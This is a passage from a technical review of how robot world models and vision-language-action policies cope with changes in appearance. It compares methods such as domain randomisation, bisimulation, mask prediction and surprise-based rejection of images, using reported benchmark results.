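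A likely reason is that a video generator's autoencoder has to reproduce the picture, so its compressed frames must record the pattern of a tablecloth as faithfully as the position of a cup. DINOv3 instead learned features that stay similar when an image changes superficially. *Ego Guidance* (2026) found a similar contrast when it trained a VLA to predict the future frame in different encodings. The VLA scored 76.2% on LIBERO-Plus when trained to predict the features of SigLIP2, an encoder trained on images and text, and 60.0% when trained to predict Wan's compressed frames.

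A policy's robustness can also depend heavily on how it uses its pretrained generator. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a Wan2.2 model on the same data. In only one version could the part that generates actions read the network's representation of future frames. That version scored 97.8% on ordinary LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.9% for the other, but on LIBERO-Plus the scores were 67.7% and 53.8%. Both versions had the same pretraining, so it cannot explain the 14-point gap on LIBERO-Plus.

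The gap also doesn't depend on generating a finished picture of the future. Zhou and colleagues preserved nearly all the benefit by running the video part of the better version just once, when the future frames were still pure noise, and keeping its output fixed while the model denoised the actions. Simple-WAM, a model they designed around this finding, reached 79.5% and ran 3.8 times as fast as the version that denoises the video fully. Zhang and colleagues found that Cosmos-Policy predicted images with distorted shapes and wrong colours under some new backgrounds, and they expect such errors to lead to bad actions. Zhou and colleagues' result suggests that the image errors and bad actions may instead have a common cause.

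Video pretraining can still be useful. In *LeanWAM* (2026), a frozen video model helps to train the policy, which reaches 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Fine-tuning the video model on the robot data as well lowered the score to 79.6%, possibly because the model lost general knowledge while adapting to a narrow set of scenes. *iWAM* (2026) similarly reports that training Fast-WAM's video model and policy jointly on LIBERO substantially degraded what pretraining had provided. *Robust-WAM* (2026) also argues for video pretraining. Its model scored 80.9%, against 45.5% for a world-action model without video pretraining, though the two differ in other ways. Other kinds of pretraining help too. In *TBD-VLA* (2026), large-scale pretraining made a VLA more robust, especially to camera changes and noise.

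Most models already handle lighting changes well, so lighting is a poor test of these explanations. TBD-VLA scored about 99% under new lighting on two of LIBERO's task suites without large-scale pretraining. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that π0.5 lost only 0.8 points.

A model may not even need to see the object it is handling to score highly on LIBERO. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) covered the target object in the camera images by varying amounts and at various stages of the task. Fast-WAM's success rate fell only from 98.8% to 93.4%, and π0.5's from 97.2% to 93.4%. The paper attributes this to the policies' reliance on remembered positions and other cues in the scene. Distractors that only resembled the target hurt performance little, but an object in the target's usual place hurt it a lot. A policy that reaches for a remembered position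 will also tolerate a change in lighting, so part of the apparent robustness to lighting may come from ignoring the image.

### Tests on real robots

Real-world tests avoid some of these shortcuts but are small. In *SUAVE*, Syed, Mercat and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a video-and-action model with the same architecture on different data. One version learned only from 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks. Others first trained on robot video with recorded actions, either alone or mixed with human video without actions. Each version made 24 attempts per task in ordinary conditions and 24 with added clutter, unfamiliar objects and altered lighting. The additional training more than doubled task scores in ordinary conditions and roughly tripled them in the altered conditions.

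Much of that gain comes from general skill. *Point Tracking Improves World Action Models* (2026) reports a similar effect: pretraining on robot video raised average success from 10.0% to 57.5% with the same number of demonstrations. If scores double in ordinary conditions and triple under perturbation, the share of ordinary performance retained under perturbation rises by about half. That is a real improvement in robustness, but Syed and colleagues changed the clutter, objects and lighting together, so we can't attribute it to any one of them.

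*Ego Guidance* changed lighting and texture separately. Its policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model that learns from first-person human video. During training, an additional branch predicts the features of a future frame, which lets the shared vision-language model learn from footage without recorded actions. The robot runs without this branch, so any benefit has to come from better internal features. In simulation, success on LIBERO-Plus rose steadily as human video increased from 0 to 1,500 hours, while success on ordinary LIBERO barely changed. However, training with unfiltered clips from Ego4D, a large public video collection, made the policy less robust than training on robot data alone.

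In the real-world tests, a two-armed robot either moved a cucumber between plates or passed a flower from one hand to the other and put it in a vase. The experimenters made one change at a time. They dimmed the white light and added a coloured light that cycled 1.5 times a second, covered the table with a checkered cloth, or placed a similar object beside the target, such as a carrot beside the cucumber. The table gives the number of successes in 10 trials.

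| Task and policy | Ordinary | Lighting | Tablecloth | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber, π0.5 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Cucumber, Ego Guidance | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Flower, π0.5 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Flower, Ego Guidance | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

On the cucumber task, Ego Guidance did slightly better than π0.5 under every change, which its developers take as a sign that predicting human video makes features less sensitive to appearance. On the flower task, it matched π0.5 under one change and did worse under the other two. The developers suggest that π0.5 benefited there from its extensive training on two-armed robots. Over both tasks and all three changes, π0.5 succeeded in 28 of 60 trials and Ego Guidance in 26 of 60, so Ego Guidance had no overall advantage.

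The individual differences are also too small to interpret. If two equally good policies had 16 successes between them in 20 trials, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 7 would occur more than half the time. The drop from ordinary conditions is much clearer. Both policies handled the flower reliably on the bare table but managed it only twice in ten attempts on the checkered cloth. On LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, new backgrounds had lowered π0.5's score by only two points.

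The flower task probably leaves less room for error, because both grippers have to meet at the right place in mid-air. The lighting test is also unusually demanding, more so than a single, permanent change of lamp would be. The robot executes each chunk of 30 actions in one second, during which the coloured light goes through one and a half cycles, so successive chunks start from differently coloured images.

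## Training world models to ignore appearance

Developers who can retrain a world model have several ways to keep a change in appearance, such as a new tablecloth, from making its planned actions worse. The most direct is to train on scenes with many different tablecloths. Other methods add a loss that makes the model represent scenes similarly if they behave alike, or train the model to predict outlines or semantic features, either alongside future images or in place of them. All of these methods can also remove information that a later task needs.

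### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* changes the training data rather than the model. The developer renders the same task with many colours, textures and lights, hoping that a new scene will look like one more variation. Tobin and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for neural networks that train in simulation and then control real robots.

If the encoder is frozen, as in DINO-WM, randomisation cannot change the latent states, so a red floor and a white floor still produce different features. Only the predictor can learn to compute the right movement in both cases. In the wallpaper example, randomisation could correct the predictor's underestimate of movement in front of new wallpaper, but not the encoder's position offset of 0.4.

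Toso and colleagues tested the method with DINO-WM on PointMaze, where the agent pushes a ball through a maze to the position shown in a goal image. The training set had 2,000 trajectories of random movement. For the randomised version, they gave 40% of the data new background colours or gradients, keeping each background constant within its trajectory. They ran 50 episodes with the ordinary background and 50 with each of five changes: a slight colour change, a colour gradient, a large colour change, a large gradient, and coloured dots that drifted through the maze without affecting the ball.

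Without randomisation, DINO-WM solved 80% of the ordinary episodes and lost an average of 21.5% of that success rate under the five changes. With randomisation, it solved 82% and lost an average of 7.8%. The slight change, the first gradient and the moving dots no longer reduced its success rate, but it still lost 22% of its success rate under the large gradient, which was outside the range of the training variations.

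Randomisation therefore works well for changes the developer has anticipated and less well for stronger ones, as the texture failures in *PhyLatent* also suggest. A developer working with a real robot can't re-render the recordings, and has to edit the images or physically change the room instead.

### States that behave alike

*Bisimulation* offers a criterion for which differences between states matter. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are again bisimilar. Exact equality is too strict for a learned model, so researchers usually work with a distance. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, give the version for a fixed policy $\pi$ as

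$$d_\pi(s, s') = \lvert r_\pi(s) - r_\pi(s') \rvert + \gamma\, W\big(P_\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, P_\pi(\cdot \mid s')\big).$$

Here $r_\pi(s)$ is the expected reward in state $s$, $P_\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ is the distribution of the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the smallest average distance, measured with $d_\pi$ itself, achievable by pairing samples from the two distributions. If each state has only one possible successor, $W$ is the distance between the two successors.

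Suppose the wallpaper robot earns more reward the closer it is to its goal. At any given position, it earns the same reward with the old wallpaper as with the new, both now and after any later actions. The distance between these two states is therefore zero, and an encoder that reproduces the distance exactly must give both images the same latent state, but it will still give different latent states to two positions with different rewards.

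The method depends on an informative reward. No two states can be further apart than the range of the reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so a constant reward makes every distance zero. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that sparse rewards are also a problem, because most of the agent's early experience has no reward and the encoder may merge states that later turn out to differ. To prevent this, they add a loss for predicting the action from successive latent states, and a bonus reward for reaching states the model predicts badly. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) instead replaces the observed reward with a predicted one, whose randomness keeps the distances above zero.

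### Agents that learn from rewards

*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) combines bisimulation with masking in an agent based on DreamerV3. During training, the method blanks out random blocks of the video, each covering a small area for a few frames. One branch encodes the blanked video, and a slowly updated copy of that branch encodes the full video. One loss trains the latent states of the two branches to match, and another trains the distances between states to follow the bisimulation equation. The agent never reconstructs the image, so training puts less pressure on it to represent the background.

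In their hardest tests, Sun and colleagues put photographs of real homes behind a simulated robot arm. When the task was to turn a tap, their agent scored 278 and their run of DreamerV3 scored 138. Random masking may hide the object that matters, which they suspect is why their agent did slightly worse than two others at balancing a thin pole.

A successor called VIBES uses a different test of what the latent state has to contain. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, train two networks to predict the next latent state. One is the ordinary predictor, which receives the present latent state and the action. The other, the adversary, receives the full history of images and actions. Training maximises

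$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\hat p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{\hat p_{\text{adv}}(s_t \mid \text{history})} + \log \hat p(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)\right].$$

If the adversary predicts better, the encoder has discarded information that affects the future, and the first term penalises it for this. The second term rewards accurate reward predictions. Neither term makes the encoder remove distractors, since an encoder that kept the entire history would also score perfectly on both. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure to discard information comes from the narrow latent state, to which they add a fixed amount of noise.

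On six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, with moving distractions and background videos that did not appear in training, VIBES averaged 701 points, the agent of Sun and colleagues 599, and DreamerV3 277. VIBES scored 606 without the adversary and 417 with image reconstruction in its place, so dropping reconstruction accounted for much of the gain. Bisimulation alone does not guarantee success, since Deep Bisimulation for Control, an earlier method without image reconstruction, averaged 68.

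The results were different on the same arm tasks with photographs of homes. Freed and colleagues measured 851 for DreamerV3 at turning the tap and 757 for VIBES, which has less than a third as many parameters. That difference could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues had reported a DreamerV3 score one-sixth as high using an unofficial implementation, so a weak baseline may explain much of their agent's apparent advantage on this task.

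DreamerV3 did this well without ignoring the background. Freed and colleagues took frames from many episodes and found each frame's five nearest neighbours in the latent space. In the cube-lifting task, 41% of DreamerV3's neighbours showed the same room as the original frame, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% by chance. DreamerV3 therefore grouped frames largely by room and still matched VIBES on the task, which agrees with the earlier argument that a large shift in the latent state can be harmless. The rooms were static and came from a pool of 88. DreamerV3 did much worse in the Distracting Control Suite, where the backgrounds were moving videos that the agent had not seen before.

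### Bisimulation without rewards

A planner that works from goal images usually has no reward signal. In JEPA-Bisim, Toso and colleagues therefore drop the reward term from the bisimulation distance. They keep DINOv2 frozen and add a small network $h$ that compresses each patch from 384 numbers to 32, so that $w = h(s)$. The predictor $P$ now works with $w$ instead of $s$, and two losses train it together with $h$:

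$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(s_{t+1}) - P(w_t, a_t) \rVert^2,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bisim}} = \mathbb{E}\Big(\lVert w_t - w'_t \rVert - \gamma\, \lVert P(w_t, a_t) - P(w'_t, a'_t) \rVert\Big)^2.$$

The first is the usual prediction loss. The second trains the distance between two states from different recordings to match $\gamma$ times the distance between their predicted next states.

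Both losses are zero if $h$ collapses, so the model also needs a regulariser. A regulariser that requires variation in every latent dimension, like PLDM's, would preserve the background, because the background dominates the main direction of variation in DINOv2's features. Toso and colleagues therefore use this kind of regulariser only for the first 50 epochs. They then switch to a version that computes the principal components of the batch and requires variation only from the second component onwards. The first component can then shrink, but the regulariser does not force it to.

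The table gives PointMaze success rates derived from the reported relative degradations. The last row is for a version that learns its own visual encoder from the PointMaze images.

| Model | Ordinary | Slight change | Gradient | Large change | Large gradient | Moving dots | Mean relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 80% | 72% | 60% | 56% | 48% | 78% | 21.5% |
| DINO-WM, randomised | 82% | 82% | 82% | 68% | 64% | 82% | 7.8% |
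| JEPA-Bisim with DINOv2 | 78% | 80% | 76% | 86% | 78% | 82% | −3.1% |
| JEPA-Bisim from scratch | 68% | 44% | 70% | 26% | 36% | 64% | 29.4% |

A negative degradation means that JEPA-Bisim did slightly better with altered backgrounds than with the ordinary one, succeeding in 43 of 50 episodes instead of 39. That difference is well within chance, and there is no reason for a large colour change to help. These backgrounds therefore seem to have had no measurable effect on it.

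Across all five changes, JEPA-Bisim solved 201 of 250 episodes and DINO-WM trained on randomised data solved 189, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider under the two large changes, where JEPA-Bisim solved 82 of 100 episodes and DINO-WM solved 66. JEPA-Bisim seems to cope better with backgrounds beyond the range of the randomised data, and about equally well with backgrounds within it.

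Toso and colleagues ran the comparison with a planning horizon of five steps. When they extended it to 25, JEPA-Bisim's success with the ordinary background rose from 78% to 94%. That gain of 16 percentage points is about what DINO-WM lost on average to the new backgrounds. They don't report DINO-WM's results at 25 steps, but the longer horizon might also reduce some of its losses.

On Push-T, both models had only 1,000 training samples. DINO-WM lost an average of 47.6% of its success rate under the five changes and JEPA-Bisim lost 7.8%, but JEPA-Bisim also had a lower success rate before the changes, at 36% against 48%. The models were therefore closer in episodes solved than in the share of success lost. DINO-WM solved 19 of 50 episodes under the slight change and 19 of 50 under the first gradient, while JEPA-Bisim solved 18 under each. JEPA-Bisim's advantage came entirely from the other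 three changes, under which it solved 47 of 150 episodes and DINO-WM solved 25.

Averaged over the five changes, the success rates were 33% for JEPA-Bisim and 25% for DINO-WM. If a share $q$ of a robot's episodes had such altered backgrounds and the rest were ordinary, the two models would do equally well when

$$48 - 23q = 36 - 3q, \qquad q = 0.6.$$

On these figures, JEPA-Bisim is the better choice only if most episodes look unfamiliar. The estimate is rough, because a 12-point gap over 50 ordinary episodes could be due to chance. A model trained on the full 18,500 trajectories might also behave differently, and the Push-T comparison does not include domain randomisation.

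### What the theory supports

Toso and colleagues argue that the reward term is unnecessary because the transitions alone define a meaningful equivalence between states. The mathematics does not support this. Without rewards, the bisimulation equation becomes

$$d_\pi(s, s') = \gamma\, W\big(P_\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, P_\pi(\cdot \mid s')\big).$$

Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two states. The right-hand side is at most $\gamma D$, so $D \le \gamma D$. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $D$ must be zero. The only bounded solution therefore makes the distance between every pair of states zero. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that this collapsed solution exists when the reward is always zero, and *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) makes the same point about bisimulation without a reward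 function.

If the wallpaper robot takes the same action from position 0 or position 1, its two possible next positions are still 1 apart. But the equation requires the distance between the current positions to be $\gamma$ times the distance between the next ones. No positive distance satisfies both conditions, so the bisimulation loss pulls different positions together, just as it does different backgrounds.

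The loss in JEPA-Bisim also differs from the reward-free equation because it draws the actions for the two states independently. If the robot is at the same position in front of two different wallpapers but moves left in one recording and right in the other, the next states differ. The loss then pushes the two starting states apart, although the equation would give them zero distance.

To support dropping the term, Toso and colleagues trained a reward predictor as a diagnostic and saw its loss fall almost to zero early on. The reward on PointMaze was therefore easy to predict, but differences in reward could still contribute to the distance. A nearly constant reward would also be easy to predict, yet it would leave the collapse unsolved.

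They also give a bound that is meant to guarantee similar planning costs for states that differ only in appearance. Suppose that the distance between any two encodings differs from $d_\pi$ by at most $\varepsilon$, and that no encoding is longer than $H$. Let $J_T(s)$ be the expected discounted sum of goal costs over $T$ steps from state $s$. According to their theorem,

$$\lvert J_T(s) - J_T(s') \rvert \le 8HT\, d_\pi(s, s').$$

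The error $\varepsilon$ is one of the assumptions but does not appear in the bound. In the proof in the appendix, each step contributes up to $4H$ times the distance between two encodings, which can be as large as $d_\pi + \varepsilon$. Carrying both parts through all $T$ steps gives

$$\lvert J_T(s) - J_T(s') \rvert \le 4H\left(T\, d_\pi(s, s') + \varepsilon \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \gamma^i\right).$$

The proof removes the second part by assuming that $\varepsilon$ is no larger than $d_\pi(s, s')$, which at most doubles the first part and turns the 4 into an 8. The theorem does not state this condition. In the most important case, where two images differ only in their background, the distance should be zero, so the condition fails unless the encoder is perfect.

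Restoring $\varepsilon$ doesn't make the guarantee useful. Since $d_\pi$ is zero for every pair of states, the assumption about $\varepsilon$ now means that no two encodings are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. A planner needs an encoder that keeps different positions well apart, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least as large as the largest distance between encodings. A bound that loose provides no specific information about backgrounds. It also applies to the policy that collected the data, which moved at random on PointMaze, rather than to the actions that CEM selects.

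The measured robustness still stands, but something other than the bisimulation equation must keep the states distinct. The variance regulariser does this directly. The pretrained features evidently matter a great deal too, since the version trained from scratch lost 29.4% on average, more than plain DINO-WM, while of the versions built on two other pretrained encoders, one lost 3.0% and the other lost nothing. Compressing each patch to 32 numbers may also discard background detail.

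It is unclear how much the bisimulation loss itself contributes. Except in the randomised baseline, Toso and colleagues changed the backgrounds only at test time, so the loss had no training pairs that showed the same maze with two different backgrounds. Training the same compressed model with the regulariser but without the bisimulation loss would show how much the loss contributes.

A different criterion might work better for recordings without rewards. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) replaces equal rewards in the definition with equal control over a single step. The new term in the equation can differ between states even when their rewards don't, so setting every distance to zero is no longer automatically a solution.

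### Predicting masks

*Mask World Model* (Lou, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model for robot control that predicts *semantic masks* instead of future pictures. A semantic mask is an image that marks which pixels belong to the gripper, the cup or another relevant object, without showing colour or texture.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the masks of future frames from ordinary camera images. Lou and colleagues paint each mask as a picture with one fixed colour per object, which lets them reuse the autoencoder of an existing video generator. In the second stage, they attach a network that generates actions and train the whole system, apart from the autoencoder, on the action loss alone. A separate segmentation program supplies the masks for training, but the robot needs only its cameras afterwards.

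They compared this model with GE-Act, which predicts ordinary video, and with the VLA π0. The four tasks for a real Franka arm were putting bread and a hot dog in a basket, putting a pen in a drawer, pouring water into a bowl and shelving a book. Each model was trained on the same 50 demonstrations per task. In the tests, they changed the tablecloth, the brightness of the lighting and the colour of the objects, one at a time, and ran 20 trials of each task under each condition. The retention figures are averages across the three changes.

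| Model | Ordinary | Background | Lighting | Object colour | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask World Model | 67.5% | 27.5% | 56.3% | 42.5% | 0.62 |
| GE-Act | 23.8% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 15.0% | 0.53 |
| π0 | 38.8% | 13.8% | 17.5% | 26.3% | 0.49 |

Mask World Model had the highest success rate in every condition, but much of its lead was already present under ordinary conditions. When the light changed, it retained 83% of its ordinary success rate and GE-Act retained 79%. With new object colours, both retained 63%, and π0 retained 68%. Mask World Model clearly retained more than GE-Act only in the background test, which used new tablecloths. It retained 41% and GE-Act 16%, though GE-Act's figure is based on three successes in 80 trials. Predicting masks may well reduce dependence on the tablecloth, but the model still lost more than half of its ordinary success rate when the tablecloth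 changed.

One reason may be that the masks are only a training target. The input is still a camera picture with the new tablecloth in it, and the network may not find the same objects there. The second training stage also has no mask loss, so the features can drift back towards whatever helps with the demonstrations.

Simulated tests on the standard LIBERO tasks compare masks with ordinary video more closely, though without any change of appearance. Switching to masks raised the average success rate from 67.5% to 81.0% for a system that first generates the future image and then infers actions from it. The switch made almost no difference for a system that takes actions from the model's internal features, as the final Mask World Model does (91.9% with video and 91.8% with masks). Lou and colleagues describe the second result as an improvement from 87.3%, but their video scores for the four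 groups of tasks average 91.9%.

Masks also require someone to decide which objects matter. In the real-robot tests, the labels covered the arm and each task's objects. This is practical for four known tasks but harder for a robot that may receive any instruction.

### Aligning predictions with semantic features

*Robust-WAM* keeps the video prediction and adds a second training target. It inserts extra vectors, called query tokens, into the part of a world-action model that generates actions. Each predicted frame from each camera gets one query, so a robot with two cameras and eight future frames has 16. During training, the model learns to make each query's output resemble DINOv3's summary vector for the corresponding future frame in the demonstration. Because the queries and the actions exchange information, the model can generate actions using features that depend less on appearance.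 The robot does not need DINOv3 when it runs.

The real-robot test used three tasks: putting a carrot on bread, putting a kiwi in a basket and stacking cups. All demonstrations took place under white light. The test then switched to purple or cyan light without changing the scene or camera, with 25 trials per task and condition. The table combines the results for the two colours.

| Task | GE-Act, white | GE-Act, coloured | With alignment, white | With alignment, coloured |
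|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot on bread | 88% | 64% | 92% | 92% |
| Kiwi in basket | 72% | 48% | 72% | 68% |
| Stacked cups | 80% | 60% | 84% | 80% |
| Average | 80.0% | 57.3% | 82.7% | 80.0% |

The increase from 57.3% to 80.0% over 150 trials is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and performance improved on all three tasks. Both versions did about equally well in ordinary conditions, unlike in the Mask World Model results, so the gain is in robustness. The experiments did not include a comparison with training on randomised colours. Coloured light multiplies an image's red, green and blue values by different amounts, roughly as some simple image augmentations do, so training GE-Act on images augmented this way might achieve a similar effect more easily.

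In simulation, the benefit depended on how robust the original model was. On LIBERO-Plus, alignment raised FastWAM's success rate from 78.9% to 90.2% under new lighting and from 52.3% to 62.6% with new backgrounds. GE-Act's success rate went from 95.4% to 95.2% under new lighting and from 84.7% to 87.1% with new backgrounds. GE-Act had almost no room to improve under the simulated lights, which evidently affected its performance much less than real purple and cyan ones.

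In further tests, the full method raised FastWAM's total LIBERO-Plus score from 49.7% to 58.9%. The score reached only 52.7% when the target was DINOv3's summary of the current frame instead of future frames. Replacing the semantic target with features from a depth-estimation network gave 56.8%. The gain therefore comes largely from predicting a future description that leaves out fine visual detail, and less from that description being semantic.

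### The cost of invariance

A visual feature that is irrelevant to one task can define the goal of another. Suppose a red cube is on the left of a table and a blue cube of the same size is on the right, and the goal image shows them swapped. An encoder that ignores colour maps the current image and the goal image to the same latent state. The latent distance to the goal is then zero before the robot has moved, so the planner cannot find a plan that scores better than leaving the cubes where they are.

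Bisimulation with a reward avoids this mistake for the task on which it trains, because the latent state has to preserve colour if the reward depends on it. But Freed and colleagues note that their encoder discards whatever does not affect that one reward, so a new reward means learning the representation again. In their results on Reacher, where the arm has to touch a target, VIBES grouped together scenes that differed only by a rotation of the arm and target about the arm's base. This is harmless for touching the target, because the same joint movements work in each case, but it would be a serious loss if the next task were to point the arm in a particular direction.

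Reacher also shows the risk of keeping only what the robot controls, because the target's position differs between episodes and no action changes it. VIBES scored 930 with its adversary and 925 without it, while none of the other published methods in the comparison exceeded 598. Freed and colleagues suspect that many methods concentrate on the moving arm and represent the target poorly. A criterion based only on control has a similar weakness with the two cubes, which respond identically to a push.

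Planning with goal images makes it harder to choose which features the encoder should ignore, because the goals are set after training. The developer can safely exclude only features that will never define a goal, such as the wallpaper or the brightness of the lamp. The encoder must preserve the colours of movable objects, because a future goal image might depend on them.

A model trained on varied colours can still learn to represent colour. If the cubes' colours vary between recordings but stay the same within each one, the model can learn that pushing a cube of any colour moves it without changing that colour. It can then tolerate a new colour and still tell two cubes apart. Robust-WAM is also fairly likely to retain colour information, because it still has to represent colours to predict video. Mask World Model can distinguish the cubes only if they have different labels in its training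 data.

The PointMaze and Push-T tests cannot reveal this drawback, because colour never defines a goal in either. Adding a second block to Push-T, with the same shape but a different colour, would reveal it. The test would use pairs of goal images in which the two blocks have swapped places, and check whether a model that tolerates a new canvas still moves each block to the right place.

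## Detecting and handling a changed image during operation

A robot has no time to retrain when someone changes the tablecloth in the middle of a job. Its controller has only the incoming images, its most recent actions and the model's predictions to determine whether the image is unfamiliar. It must then choose whether to carry on, act more cautiously, stop or adjust the model.

### Signals of an unfamiliar image

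*Surprise* is the gap between what the model predicted and what the camera delivers. In a latent planner it is the one-step prediction error, $\lVert P(s_t, a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \rVert$. Dreamer-type models predict a probability distribution instead of a single state, so they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\;\big\Vert\;p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big].$$

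Here $h_t$ summarises the history, $p$ is the latent state predicted from the history alone, and $q$ is the estimate after image $x_t$ arrives. This is a form of *Bayesian surprise*, which *VASE* (2019) defines more generally as the divergence between an agent's beliefs before and after an observation.

Another signal is disagreement between several predictors trained from different random initial weights. Their predictions tend to agree on inputs similar to the training data and may diverge on others. A controller can also measure how far the current latent state is from those in the training data.

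These signals can miss a change, as the example of the robot and the wallpaper shows. Suppose someone hangs the wallpaper between two images, and the background value was 0 in every training state.

| Effect of the wallpaper | Surprise at the change | Surprise afterwards | Distance from training data | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background value rises to 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | None |
| Position reads 0.4 too high | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Robot stops 0.4 short |
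| Background value rises to 3 and predictor underestimates movement by a fifth | 3 | 0.2 per unit moved | 3 | Robot overshoots, then converges |

Surprise rises only once, when the wallpaper changes. After that, the predictor starts from a latent state that already includes the new wallpaper, so it predicts the wallpaper correctly. If the wallpaper was up before the first image, no earlier prediction was made without it, and surprise stays at zero in the first two cases. In a Dreamer-type model, the history $h_t$ can come to include a constant change in the same way.

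Distance from the training data doesn't fade, but here it flags the harmless change and misses the constant offset, because a position that is wrong by 0.4 is still similar to positions in the training data. An ensemble also misses the offset. All its members receive the same wrong position, and their predictions agree because each member was trained on similar positions.

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) proposes a test that needs no hand-set threshold. Let $D(\cdot)$ be the KL divergence from the estimate based on both history and image to the one based on the named input alone. The test flags an observation as novel when it violates

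$$D(\text{history}) + D(\text{image}) \le D(\text{neither}).$$

$D(\text{history})$ is the ordinary surprise. It shrinks once the history includes the wallpaper, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so a lasting change can pass this test too.

A detector that examines only predicted states also misses some of the worst predictions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, compared detectors on a simulated car whose training data never included the dangerous region. They used each detector to train a safety monitor. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states, was 0.94 with ensemble disagreement, 0.92 with the estimated density of latent states together with actions, and 0.77 with the density of latent states alone. The last detector did worse because the model,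 when it had to predict an unfamiliar event, often predicted a familiar state instead. In one rollout, the imagined car jumped from the danger zone to a safe place.

### Choosing and rejecting inputs by surprise

The most extensive test of surprise as a filter is *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues. They worked mainly with DreamerV3 and found that its surprise grew as they added stronger noise to the images. One version of their method chooses among several sensors, and another decides whether to accept the image from a single camera.

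When an agent has several sensors, it looks for the subset of inputs that gives the lowest surprise. Trying every subset of $N$ sensors takes about $2^N$ evaluations, so the method instead computes the surprise of each sensor separately and ranks the sensors to decide which to switch off. During training, the method hides random subsets of the inputs so that the model learns to handle missing ones.

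Zollicoffer and colleagues ran tests on three tasks in the driving simulator CARLA (obeying a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road) and three in Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons without hitting hazards. They disturbed some of the sensors with Gaussian noise, glare or jitter (random changes in brightness and contrast). They also tested delayed frames in CARLA and blocked views in Safety Gymnasium. The comparison included an ordinary DreamerV3 agent, one trained on images with Gaussian noise, and one trained with randomly hidden inputs but no way of choosing among them.

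The surprise-based agent was the most robust in Safety Gymnasium and generally degraded least in CARLA, where up to five sensors failed. Under Gaussian noise it roughly matched the agent trained on that noise. The ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below. But the surprise-based agent scored lower on all three driving tasks when frames were delayed, and its scores dropped sharply under strong noise or jitter, especially on the four-lane road. The tests also always left at least one sensor unaffected, which cannot be assumed for a robot with one camera.

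The selection rule also has a theoretical weakness. In a well-calibrated model, the average Bayesian surprise equals the amount of information that the sensors add to the history, so minimising surprise favours sensors that add little. An agent that ignored all its sensors would have zero surprise. The option to mark some sensors as required limits this risk.

With a single camera, the agent first reconstructs the image from a latent state computed without history. If the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above its usual average, the agent replaces the image with the model's cleaned-up version and checks again. If the cleaned-up version also fails the check, the agent rejects the image and continues from its prediction. When it next accepts an image, it resets its history to remove the accumulated drift.

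On the four-lane road, across the noise types tested, this method scored higher than an ordinary agent, a median filter and the agent of Sun and colleagues that combines masking with bisimulation. For all the methods, corrupting a larger share of frames did more harm than making the corruption stronger.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried replacing the reconstruction error with Bayesian surprise or with a ResNet-18 classifier trained on 200,000 images to recognise Gaussian noise. The table gives the mean driving scores. Their standard deviations range from 97 to 638 points, so only the larger differences between the means are informative.

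| Rejection rule and share of corrupted frames | Gaussian | Colour fringing | Jitter | Glare | Blocked view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 75% | 572 | −188 | −466 | −578 | 484 |
| Surprise, 75% | 242 | 106 | 72 | 100 | 276 |
| Classifier, 87.5% | 391 | −439 | −1,237 | −717 | 229 |
| Surprise, 87.5% | 164 | −18 | 39 | 55 | 258 |

The classifier did better on the noise it had been trained to recognise but failed badly on colour fringing, jitter and glare. Surprise scored low but never failed as badly.

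A new tablecloth differs from these disturbances because it appears in every frame. The reconstruction error does not depend on history, so it would not fade as ordinary surprise does. But if the model could not reconstruct the tablecloth, the agent might reject every image and act on predictions alone, with no clean frame to correct them as they drift.

Zollicoffer and colleagues briefly tested a lasting colour change in the survival game Crafter by turning all the grass yellow. Hiding the most surprising inputs appeared to help, but the agent also had inputs that the new colour did not directly alter, such as a map of object locations. They also applied frame rejection to the video generator Cosmos-Predict 2.5, with 75% of the input video corrupted. An automatic picture-quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810, but this test did not involve controlling an agent.

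### Uncertainty penalties and safety filters

Instead of rejecting an image, a planner can avoid actions whose outcomes the model predicts unreliably. The simplest way is to add a penalty to the goal cost of each action sequence $A$:

$$C(A) + \lambda\,u(A),$$

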